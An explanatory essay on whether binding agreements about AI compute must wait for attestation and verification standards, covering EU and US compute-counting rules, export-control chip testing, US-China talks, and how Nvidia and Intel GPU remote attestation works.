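# Technical standards for attestation and verification of AI infrastructure, and whether binding agreements must wait for them

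## What attestation, verification and standards mean here

Governments and companies are discussing commitments about how much computing power (compute) an AI developer may use, where the chips may be located, and what may run on them. Verification is the process of finding out whether another party keeps such commitments. Attestation, one tool for verification, is a signed statement by a device about its identity and software that someone else can check. A technical standard is a published specification that independent parties can build to and test against. The open question is whether a treaty, law or contract about compute has to wait until standards for attestation and verification exist.

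Onni Aarne works on compute policy at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In a short talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (2025), he said that much of the verification technology "kind of exists but hasn't been standardized". He argued that governments therefore cannot mandate it, and that "you can't have agreements about it really, if you don't have precise standards".

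Aarne uses "verifiability" to mean the ability of a data centre's operator or user to make claims about its configuration and operation that outsiders can check. He describes the existing tools, which cover single devices, as a patchwork. He wants engineers to extend them to an entire data centre and add physical security that outsiders can also check, such as tamper-evident cameras. An operator could then show that a model has a certain general architecture without revealing its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Aarne sees the use of verifiability between states as a possibility for later, but he expects customers and regulators to want it regardless.

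He argues briefly that standards are needed because an agreement has to specify what it is about, and without a standard it has nothing precise to refer to. He cites no earlier treaty and no negotiation that failed for lack of a standard. He also says that the protocols and physical security need research and development, so by his own account part of the technology is still missing.

The meaning of his sentence depends on what "it" refers to. If "it" means a verifiable data centre, the claim is close to a truism, because a law that orders operators to make their sites verifiable without defining the word lets each of them comply in its own way. A more common and much stronger claim is that no binding commitment about compute is possible until the standards are ready. Aarne's argument does not support that claim, because a government can check some promises with inspectors and paperwork.

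The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board suggests in *Verification of Frontier AI* that a verification system could come first and provide a common basis for developing standards. The board expects sophisticated on-chip verification to take a few years, and would begin with self-reporting and cryptographic audit trails, which are records that are hard to falsify afterwards. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that the rules China and the United States can negotiate will depend largely on whether anyone can verify them. A verification method can work before any standards body has published it.

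Work on the gap that Aarne described has started. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, a study that Aarne mentored, Ruiloba Portilla (2025) reviewed existing security standards as groundwork for minimum verifiability requirements, which had yet to be written. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers met at the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) to discuss the technical foundations needed to produce evidence about an AI system from training through deployment.

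### Chips, attestation and verification

An AI data centre is a building or campus full of servers. Their most important chips are accelerators, which do the many multiplications that AI models need. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the best-known kind. Fast network links join thousands of accelerators so that they can work on one job. That job may be training, which sets a model's weights, or inference, which runs the finished model for its users.

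People who want to verify promises about AI focus on compute because it is easier to check than the alternatives. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that developers cannot reliably show others what goes on inside their own models, and anyone can copy data and algorithms. Chips are physical and countable, and they use a lot of electricity. TSMC makes roughly 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. The Board also says that the compute used for frontier training has doubled about every six months over the past decade, so a frontier developer is unlikely to manage without a large, visible installation.

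Attestation lets a customer who rents a GPU in a distant data centre check, for example, that it is a real Nvidia chip with the latest security updates. The chip supplies a signed statement, and the customer's software checks the signature. Confidential computing creates a trusted execution environment, an area of the machine whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read, and uses attestation to let an outsider check which code is running inside it.

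Suppose a firm promises not to train any model above a certain size, and produces valid attestations from all 20,000 accelerators in its data centre. Every attestation may be true, but if the firm has another 20,000 accelerators in a building it never declared, it can do the forbidden training run there, on chips that send no attestations. Attestations from declared chips therefore cannot provide completeness, the assurance that every relevant chip and workload has been declared.

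So verification needs tools besides attestation. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists human-led audits, software mechanisms, hardware mechanisms and protection for whistleblowers. Attestation by chips is a hardware mechanism. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a longer study from Oxford, also lists hardware verifiability alongside cryptography, electrical infrastructure, institutions' record systems and the enclosures around the machines.

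"Attest" has two senses that are easy to confuse. The UN Board defines verification as the ability of one party "to attest to the actions of another party", using the word in its everyday sense of vouching. In the technical literature, a device attests to its own state, and a person or institution then decides what to believe.

### Three kinds of standard

Formal standards come from bodies in which countries are represented. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) admits one national standards body per country, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose members are states. Their procedures are slow, but the United States and China are represented in both.

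Consortium standards come from firms and engineers who need their products to work together. The Trusted Computing Group, an association of companies, wrote the specification for the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip common in modern PCs. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's basic protocols, has no formal membership and is a consortium only in a loose sense, but it belongs in this group because governments have no votes in it. A consortium's specification can also become an international standard. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adopted the Trusted Platform Module specification as ISO/IEC 11889.

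The remaining kind is one vendor's practice that everyone else follows. Nvidia decides what its GPUs sign and in what format, and anyone who wants to check an Nvidia GPU has to work with that. The format may be well documented and usable, but Nvidia can change it with the next product, and a Chinese chipmaker has little reason to copy it.

Aarne asks for "precise standards" without specifying which kind, and the kind affects how long anyone would have to wait. Two American firms could probably write a vendor's practice into a contract now, but rival states would want a standard that neither side's companies control.

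### Four kinds of commitment

Most compute commitments under discussion cap training, limit where compute can be located, restrict what may be run, or require reporting. Verifiers must do quite different things to check each type.

The first example is a cap on training, such as a promise that no training run will exceed 10^26 operations. An accelerator that can do 10^15 operations a second, and reaches 40 per cent of that in practice, would need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds for such a run, or about 2.9 million days. With 30,000 of these chips, the run would take a little over three months. No single chip records the total, so the checker has to know how much work each chip did and which pieces of work belong to the same model, including pieces that the developer ran in another building or after a pause. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues,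 2025) argues that hardware mechanisms could report the quantity of compute and the configuration of the cluster in a form that others can verify.

American export rules are an existing example of a limit on location. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, the H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that buyers in China can obtain under licence. An inspector has to know where each more advanced chip is now, which may not be where the seller shipped it. Knowing the location is not enough if a customer in one country can rent chips in another, a workaround that the UN Scientific Advisory Board had warned about. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on such remote access, including access by Chinese entities to data centres overseas. Enforcing these rules requires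 knowing who the customer is as well as where the chip is.

Aarne's example of a rule on what may be run is a requirement that a particular model operate only with particular safeguards against misuse. The checker needs to know which model and surrounding software the machines have loaded, and that users cannot bypass the safeguards to reach the model. Rules about purposes are harder to check. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* includes among its examples a list of banned uses, such as fraud and covert influence campaigns. The same model running the same code can write a shop's newsletter or a fraudster's email, so a checker would have to learn something about what people ask the model to do, and most customers would object to that.

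A duty to report is harder to verify than it sounds. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a version in which a developer notifies its government, or a designated international body, before it trains a highly capable model, and the compute supplier confirms the notification before granting access. A verifier has to check that the report is accurate and, harder still, that no developer failed to report. A developer that owns its data centres has no outside supplier to confirm its notification. The Board cautions that self-reporting does not replace external oversight.

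How much of this is possible today depends on who is checking whom. The Board considers it possible, now or in the near future, to verify the amount of compute, its division between training and inference, its location, and compliance with safety-testing protocols. It reports no consensus on hardware methods for use between rival states. Expert estimates range from production at scale in two years, for tens of millions of dollars, to total impossibility.

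### The US-China talks and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue under the Trump administration in September 2026, shortly before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. The White House's subsequent fact sheet on the summit uses "super intelligence" (SI), President Trump's preferred term for AI. The passage in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) establishes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange due no later than November, and provides for a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese release, in Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), has the same two items. Neither passage provides for verification or sets a limit on compute that would need it. Trump told reporters afterwards that the United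 States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*) and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China.

By mid-November the incident channel was still not operational, according to VOA (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would use the coming Shenzhen meeting to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems.

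The leaders met there on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump announced the next day that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". He gave no details of their content, timing or application, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

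Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions that AI makes. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes that understanding. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that they have not settled which operations count as major or how much human participation is enough. The Shenzhen talks therefore produced no public verification provision either. The understanding is also a weak test of Aarne's claim, because it is unwritten and so not legally binding.

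The demand for something firmer has come partly from inside the companies. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The count had reached 1,224 by the time the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do AI research. They do not ask for a pause, and they say the world lacks those tools today.

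The statement does not contain the words "verification" or "standard". Its closest reference to either is a mention of existing work to "monitor frontier model releases". Fortune (2026), discussing the statement, wrote of a need to verify that a slowdown is happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time, and compared the idea with nuclear arms control. One signatory, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, called for "credible, verifiable international coordination" in his own comment accompanying the statement.

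## What a compute commitment must specify

Before anyone can verify a promise about compute, the parties must agree on what would break it. An inspector has nothing to check in a promise like "We will not train dangerously large models." A numerical limit, such as "No training run will exceed 5 × 10^25 operations," is much better but still leaves a lot unspecified.

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) defines a precise rule as one that states unambiguously what it requires, allows or forbids, leaving less room for reasonable people to interpret it differently. It treats precision as separate from obligation (whether the rule is legally binding) and delegation (whether a third party has authority to interpret and apply it), so an agreement can have plenty of one and little of another. Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, binds members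 to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament but names no procedure, deadline or number. A compute treaty could also be binding but vague, and then nobody could say with much confidence who had broken it.

The same paper uses "standard" in the legal sense, which is nearly the opposite of the engineering sense. It contrasts a rule, such as "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour", with a standard, such as "Do not drive recklessly", which a court applies afterwards to the facts of each case. Standards work in domestic law because courts and agencies can interpret them. Few such bodies exist between states, so the state whose conduct is in question usually interprets the standard itself. Abbott and colleagues therefore think precision is especially important in international agreements. They class the US-Soviet arms control treaties as binding and precise, with little authority given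 to third parties, and a compute treaty between rivals would probably have to be similar.

### A cap of 5 × 10^25 operations

Suppose a developer accepts that cap and then trains a model on 16,000 Nvidia H100s for 90 days. Each H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second for dense 16-bit arithmetic. "16-bit" refers to the space each number takes up, and "dense" means that the chip does every multiplication instead of skipping some of the zeros. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain a formula for this situation:

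C = N × L × H × U

C is the total compute, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip, and U the utilisation, the average share of peak speed that the chips reach. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so C is about 1.23 × 10^26 × U.

The run complies with the cap only if utilisation was no higher than 40.6 per cent. At 40 per cent it used about 4.9 × 10^25 operations, and at 45 per cent about 5.5 × 10^25. An inspector who counted every chip and stayed on site for all 90 days would know N, L and H exactly, but could not tell whether the developer had complied without also knowing the utilisation.

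To turn the cap into something checkable, the parties would have to agree on:

- the unit, which here is single operations and could instead be chip-hours or electricity
- the counting rule, which determines the operations that go into the total
- the boundary, meaning which chips, which runs and which dates
- the tolerance, or how far a declared figure may be from the true one
- the evidence that a checker will accept, such as job logs, electricity bills or signed statements from the chips
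- who decides when the evidence is disputed

A compute commitment can easily draw the boundary in the wrong place. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold for computing clusters at 10^20 operations a second (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The 16,000 H100s in the example could finish a run of 5 × 10^25 operations in about three months, yet their combined peak is about 1.6 × 10^19 operations a second, roughly a sixth of that threshold.

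Several members of an expert working group on export controls point out in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) that if a developer can divide a job among ten clusters, a monitoring threshold might have to be ten times lower than the run it is meant to detect. A threshold that low starts to cover universities and ordinary companies, and someone then has to compare activity across many customers' accounts to find the parts of the same run.

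### How the European Union counts

The EU already has a compute threshold in binding law. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The Act does not limit how far a provider can exceed the threshold, but the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing it or learning that it will. That can be before training starts, because developers plan their compute in advance. The provider can argue that its model is an exception.

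The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024 with a compute threshold but only a general description of what to count towards it. The European Commission published its guidelines in July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply. So for almost a year, the EU had a binding threshold but no official method for measuring compute against it.

Providers may use the hardware formula above or calculate compute from the model's design. For many large language models, the second method simplifies to C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. The 6 is a rule of thumb. Running a token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working backwards to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 20.5 trillion tokens therefore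 takes about 4.9 × 10^25 operations, the same as the compliant run.

The second formula doesn't contain utilisation, so an inspector could use it to check the first. But the inspector would need to know the sizes of the model and its training data, and many developers keep both secret.

The Commission accepts any method that the provider believes in good faith to be accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. It asks for that figure to two significant digits, with a description of how the provider arrived at it. This seems reasonable to me for a duty to notify, but only because a wrong estimate leads to some paperwork.

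Under a cap with the same margin, however, a developer's report of 4.9 × 10^25 would be within the margin if the real total were anywhere from 3.4 to 6.4 × 10^25. To be sure that nobody exceeded the cap, the parties would have to reject any declared figure above about 3.8 × 10^25.

The counting rule can move the total by more than that.

Number format is the simplest case. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. If the developer trains in 8-bit for the same 90 days and again reaches 40 per cent of the peak, it performs about 9.8 × 10^25 operations. The European Commission counts every operation equally whatever its format, so this run would be nearly twice the cap under its rule. If an 8-bit operation counted as half a 16-bit one, the total would still be 4.9 × 10^25.

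Developers also repeat calculations on purpose to save memory. They commonly discard intermediate results during training and compute them again when needed. If a developer does this throughout, the chips perform about eight operations for every six in the formula. The Commission does not count the repeats. If repeats made up a quarter of the chips' operations in the 45 per cent run, the chips' counters would show 5.5 × 10^25, but the countable total would be about 4.2 × 10^25, so the run that breached the cap would comply.

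The compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material written by another model, counts even if the developer discards the text. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. Suppose the developer in the 40 per cent run used a model with 200 billion parameters to write 10 trillion tokens and kept one trillion. Generating all 10 trillion took about 4 × 10^24 operations, which brings the total to 5.3 × 10^25, over the cap. If only the retained text counted, the total would be just under 5.0 × 10^25. But a provider can exclude all of this compute if the data is publicly accessible, so publishing the text would bring the run back under the cap.

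The Commission treats everything that a provider does to a model after the start of its main training run as part of the same model, including later fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. The 40 per cent run has less than 10^24 operations to spare, which the same cluster would use up in about a day and a half. An outside company can do more training before it takes on a provider's duties. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on those duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which here would be about 1.6 × 10^25 operations.

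Distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of an older "parent" model, is a bigger gap. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the parent. Two models trained with 4.9 × 10^25 operations each would comply with the cap, even if the second had learned from the first. Abbott and colleagues warn that drafters can use precise language to create loopholes as well as to close them.

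The Commission concedes that it cannot list everything that should count. Its guidelines say that providers should include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and the examples illustrate this. Lawyers call this kind of general test a standard, and it can work because the EU has institutions to apply it. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The United States and China share no court or commission that could interpret and enforce a treaty in this way.

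The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is also becoming outdated. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of it among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would pass 10^25 within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. At the end of July, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave the guidelines' original figure of 10^23 operations for the separate question of whether a model is general-purpose.

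All of these figures come from the developers. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had no independent technical means of checking reported training compute.

### How the United States rates chips

American export controls use a different unit, total processing performance (TPP), which rates a chip by its speed. The US control list defines it as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

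MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. The formula multiplies it by 2 because each step consists of a multiplication and an addition. Nvidia's figure for the H100, 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, already includes that doubling, so the chip's TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. In 8-bit arithmetic the chip is twice as fast but the numbers are half as long, so the TPP is the same.

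Unlike the EU's count, TPP therefore adjusts for number format. If negotiators took their list of restricted chips from American law and their limit on training runs from European guidelines, their agreement would treat an 8-bit operation in two contradictory ways. It would then be imprecise in Abbott and colleagues' sense, which also requires the rules in a set to fit together.

TPP measures what a chip could do, so it can't replace a count of the operations performed. The 16,000 H100s have the same combined TPP whether they are running or switched off.

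### The laboratory test for H200 chips

The United States does require someone other than the seller to test the hardware in one case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. Until then, the Bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, had presumed that it would refuse licences to ship advanced computing chips to China. It now considers each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but essentially the same processor, which puts it well within the TPP limit.

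An independent laboratory must review each shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and do the testing there. No company from China, Macau or the other countries in the Bureau's Country Group D:5 may control it, and it may have no financial stake in the exporter, the buyer or any other party to the sale. It can test a representative sample that it chooses itself. It then certifies that the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and speed of connection to other chips are at or below the figures in the licence application.

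The Bureau of Industry and Security specified in some detail who may test and what they must confirm, but it named no test procedure, sample size or margin of error. TPP is a theoretical peak, so a real chip will score somewhat lower in a test, and lower still if the test is badly tuned. Because the certificate only has to show that the chip is "at or below" its declared performance, a poor test favours the exporter.

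The rule defines its quota in two ways. In the introduction, the Bureau of Industry and Security limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50 per cent of shipments to customers in the United States. In the regulation itself, it applies the limit to the combined TPP of those shipments. The two limits are equivalent if every unit is identical, but could differ if an exporter counted faster and slower versions as one product. A Bureau press release also describes the test as verifying the product's "performance and security", although none of the four quantities that the laboratory certifies concerns security.

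The Bureau made all this binding on the day of publication. It could do so without a published test method because it also decides disputes. It grants the licences and may disqualify a laboratory at any time for any reason. China would hardly accept a treaty that gave one American agency those powers.

The test also had a fiscal purpose. Tang and Tran explain that routing the chips from Taiwan to China through an American laboratory lets the United States collect a 25 per cent tariff on them. They cite an estimate that Chinese buyers could obtain just under a million H200s under the rule, which does not give them access to Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips. By February 2026, however, Beijing was reportedly approving imports selectively, in some cases only if the buyer also bought Chinese chips. Tang and Tran worry most that, after delivery, American officials have little ability to see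 who uses the chips or for what. The laboratory test cannot help with that because it ends before the chips leave the United States.

### Quantities without an agreed measurement method

Utilisation is the most awkward of these, because a difference of five percentage points decided the example. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that inspectors compare the work a developer declares with the total inferred from sensors such as power meters. They would need to know what utilisation a given job should reach on a given cluster and how much power it should draw, which the paper lists among the open research problems.

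In principle, the chips could report how many operations they perform. H100s already have counters for this, but Ansari points out that the counters are for debugging and that firmware can access them, so they offer little protection against an owner who wants to cheat. Tamper-resistant meters on the chip still need research and development. Electricity is easier to meter from outside, but a weather simulation can produce power readings much like those of a training run. Ansari found no published study of how often an inspector using such readings would confuse the two.

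There is no agreed way to total the compute used by a run across several sites. A cloud company's billing records cover only its own machines, and exclude the customer's use of a competitor's machines or of hardware the customer owns. An outsider would also struggle to distinguish recomputation that saves memory from extra training that the developer would rather not declare. Baker and colleagues outline options for this accounting, but many of the technologies they describe don't exist yet or have had no serious testing.

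Some of the Commission's categories depend on facts that no instrument could record. Compute spent on an experiment counts if the developer puts the experiment's output into the training data, but not if the experiment improved the model only through what people learned from it. The chips do the same work in both cases, so an inspector would have to read the developer's files and question its staff.

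## How a chip proves its identity and software

Inspectors can get much better evidence of which chip an accelerator is and what software it started with than of how many operations it has performed. They cannot yet rely on the chip to report that count. Cloud customers already use remote attestation to check a chip's identity and starting software, so chipmakers have documented the procedure in detail.

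Suppose a company wants to run its AI model on a rented server with eight Nvidia B200 accelerators. It has encrypted the model's weights and will release the decryption key only if the server can keep the weights secret from its owner. A treaty inspector would have different concerns but follow much the same steps.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), published by the IETF as RFC 9334, defines terms for the parties and the information they exchange, but does not prescribe a message format. In the example, the server is the attester, which produces signed measurements called evidence. A verifier checks the evidence and issues a result. The company is the relying party, which decides how to act on the result.

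The verifier needs something to compare the evidence with. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches that the device's key and measuring hardware are genuine. A reference value provider publishes the measurements that approved hardware and software should produce. One organisation can fill several roles, and Nvidia normally acts as endorser, reference value provider and verifier for its own GPUs.

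### The confidential virtual machine

The company rents a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on part of a physical server. A confidential virtual machine is a trusted execution environment in which the processor encrypts the memory to keep the server's owner from reading it. Intel's version is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

The GPUs are outside the processor, so the model and its data have to pass through ordinary memory to reach them. In Nvidia's design, the virtual machine and the GPU encrypt whatever they send each other and transfer it through a "bounce buffer" between them.

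According to Intel (2026), a GPU is not a complete trusted execution environment on its own. It depends on the confidential virtual machine to establish trust in the GPU and manage the encrypted channel. A report from the GPU alone would show that a genuine GPU had produced it, but not that the same GPU would run the company's work. Intel therefore recommends composite attestation, which checks the virtual machine and the GPUs together.

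Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports that throughput fell by between 1 and 7.5 per cent with the protection on, for a model with 397 billion parameters. Nvidia ran these tests itself, and they covered only inference, so they don't show how much the protection would slow a training run.

### A key from the factory

During manufacture, Nvidia fuses a private signing key into each GPU in its Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Software, firmware and the host server never have access to this key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the GPU's signatures, but not to produce them. A chain of certificates, each signed with the key above it, connects the public key to Nvidia.

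A manufacturer can create such a key outside the chip and copy it in, but anyone who intercepts the copy can impersonate the chip. Alternatively, the chip can generate its own key and never release the secret half. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the factory still has to protect the public half on its way to certification, because an attacker who swapped in another key would get a genuine certificate for a fake device.

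### Each stage of start-up measures the next

Measuring software means computing its hash, a short number calculated from the file. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a device that starts in three stages. Code in read-only memory runs first and hashes the bootloader, the small program that loads the operating system. It then starts the bootloader, which hashes the core of the operating system before starting it. The order matters because a malicious program that was already running could report a false hash of itself.

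The device also has to stop later stages from rewriting earlier measurements. A common method, which Intel uses in TDX, is a register that software can add to but not overwrite:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ m)

R is the register's value, m is the hash of the next component, ‖ joins R and m end to end, and H is the hash function. If somebody has altered the operating system, the altered system's hash enters the register before it runs. The altered system can add further values afterwards, but to get back to the approved value it would have to find an input that produces a chosen hash, which is infeasible.

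Nothing measures the read-only code that starts the boot process. Birkholz and colleagues call such components roots of trust, and the verifier can rely only on the endorser's statements about them.

Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes the hashes used on the company's BlueField-3 network processor. One covers the hardware configuration and the first replaceable firmware to run, and another covers the firmware that runs afterwards. For GPUs, Nvidia publishes reference values for the driver and for the VBIOS, the card's start-up firmware.

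Intel's sample result for a confidential virtual machine contains a hash of the machine's initial contents and four of the registers described above. One of the four, available for measuring applications, contains only zeros, so nothing had been recorded there. Attestation covers only software that somebody has arranged to measure. If none of the measurements include the company's own program, the company cannot use even a perfect result to check that program.

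### A fresh number and a signature

The verifier now sends a nonce, a random number that it has not used before. A program in the virtual machine passes it to the GPU's driver and asks for evidence. On Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, the driver forwards the request to a processor on the GPU, which returns its measurements with a signature, according to a user's post on Nvidia's developer forum (*What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*). The driver could withhold the measurements, but any change to them would invalidate the signature.

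The nonce proves that the chip signed the report after the verifier sent the number. It does not prove that the measurements are equally recent, because a device may have stored them at start-up. In one of the schemes that Birkholz and colleagues describe, the verifier can calculate the greatest age that a measurement could have:

maximum age = time since the verifier sent the nonce + age of the measurement when the chip signed it

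If the server started 21 days ago and its answer arrives in two seconds, the measurement may be 21 days and two seconds old. The nonce shows only that the answer was produced within those two seconds. The 21-day figure comes from the attester's own timekeeping, so the verifier also has to decide whether to trust that.

Instead of using a nonce, a chip can sign the time, but many trusted execution environments have no clock they can trust. Another option is for a central service to periodically broadcast a new number for all the chips to include in their evidence. This would save an inspector from tracking a separate nonce for every chip in a large data centre. However, an attacker who delayed the broadcasts could make the verifier accept old evidence as current.

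Nvidia describes attestation as "typically a one-time startup event". That is reasonable for the company, which has to decide only once whether to release its key. An inspector who wanted to know what a cluster ran during 90 days of training would need repeated checks and the age of the measurements in each one.

### Intel's verifier and Nvidia's services

The program in the virtual machine sends all the evidence to Intel Trust Authority, Intel's online verifier. Intel checks the evidence about its own processor and forwards the GPU evidence to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). One request can cover up to eight GPUs, which is enough for the company's server.

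Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, engineers at Intel and Nvidia, describe how NRAS checks the evidence. It fetches the reference values from another Nvidia service, which distributes them in signed files called Reference Integrity Manifests (RIMs). It uses a third Nvidia service to check whether the certificates are still valid. It then compares the GPU's measurements with the reference values and signs its findings. Intel includes those findings in the result that it signs for the company.

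The GPU half of the check therefore depends on Nvidia for the certified key, the reference values, the certificate status and the verdict. If NRAS is unavailable, Intel issues no result for a composite request. If NRAS is slow, the nonce may expire before the check finishes.

A customer can do some of this work itself. Intel offers a local verifier that replaces the call to NRAS but still gets its reference values and certificate status from Nvidia. Nvidia also documents how to use Trustee, a program that the customer runs on a machine it trusts and that releases secrets only if the evidence passes. In the set-up Nvidia describes, Trustee sends the GPU evidence to NRAS, so Nvidia still decides whether that evidence passes.

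Sites with no internet connection can use Trust Outpost, which stores reference values and certificate data on the customer's premises. Access requires an agreement with Nvidia, according to the company's *Customer-Managed Attestation*. The stored data also goes out of date, so a site with last month's data would still accept a key that Nvidia revoked yesterday.

Nvidia controls the terms of access as well. In 2025 it announced that users would need an account key for its attestation services from 15 August, and that it would slow down requests without one. It does not allow customers of its research tier to use the service in production. It also collects the IP address behind each request and the identity of the GPU. A treaty body that used NRAS would need a commercial arrangement with Nvidia, which would learn which chips the body was checking and when. A rival state also might not trust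 a key that Nvidia installed.

### What each check prevents

The table shows some of the fields for one GPU in Intel's sample result. Some repeat what the chip reported, and others record what the verifier found. The meanings come mostly from Nvidia's list of the fields, *GPU Claims*.

| Field and sample value | Meaning | Fraud it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| `eat_nonce`: dfd20f0d… | The random number for this request | Sending an old, favourable report again |
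| `ueid`: 83726109… | An identifier unique to the device | Counting one GPU twice |
| `hwmodel`: GB100 | The hardware model | Declaring a different chip from the one installed |
| Report signature verified: true | The signature matches the report | Editing the report on its way to the verifier |
| Certificate status: valid | The certificate is neither expired nor revoked | Signing with an invented or withdrawn key |
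| `measres`: success | The measurements match the reference values | Running altered firmware |
| Driver version: 590.48.01 | The version of the GPU driver | Going back to an old version with a known flaw |
| `dbgstat`: disabled | The debugging functions are off | Using debugging access to spy on or alter the work |

Without the certificate check, anyone could generate a key on a laptop and sign measurements for a GPU that doesn't exist. Without the reference values, a verifier would accept altered firmware on a genuine chip. The chip would correctly report and sign the altered firmware's hash, but the verifier couldn't tell that it didn't match the approved firmware.

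Revocation is especially important for these GPUs because the certificates in Intel's sample expire on 31 December 9999, which leaves Nvidia no other practical way to withdraw one. If a verifier didn't check for revocation, an attacker who had extracted the key from one chip could use it indefinitely to sign attestation reports for chips that don't exist.

The revocation check needs its own nonce, or an attacker could replay an old answer from before the certificate was revoked. Nvidia's verifier records whether that nonce matches. However, the sample command in Nvidia's *API Documentation* for checking a certificate's status omits the nonce and doesn't verify the signature on the answer. This is harmless in a demonstration, but an inspectorate that copied the command into its own verifier could be fooled by a forged answer.

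The driver version has to satisfy a policy as well as match a reference value, because an old driver with a serious security flaw can still match the value Nvidia published for it. Attestation doesn't show which versions are too old, so somebody has to decide that when setting the policy.

### Who decides what is good enough

Birkholz and colleagues distinguish the verifier's policy for judging evidence from the relying party's policy for acting on the results. Another of Intel's samples shows why the relying party needs its own policy.

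In that sample, the GPUs pass every check and Nvidia's overall verdict is "true", but Intel's part of the result lists the processor as "OutOfDate", with six security advisories that apply to it. Intel still issued the result. Its simplest example policy checks only the GPU verdict and would accept this machine, although Intel intends most of its examples as fragments for customers to combine. The company would have to decide whether six open advisories were acceptable for its model weights.

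In another sample, one GPU passes and the other's measurements don't match. Intel leaves it to the relying party to decide whether to tolerate the mismatched GPU, quarantine it or take it offline. The parties to an agreement about compute would have to settle this in advance.

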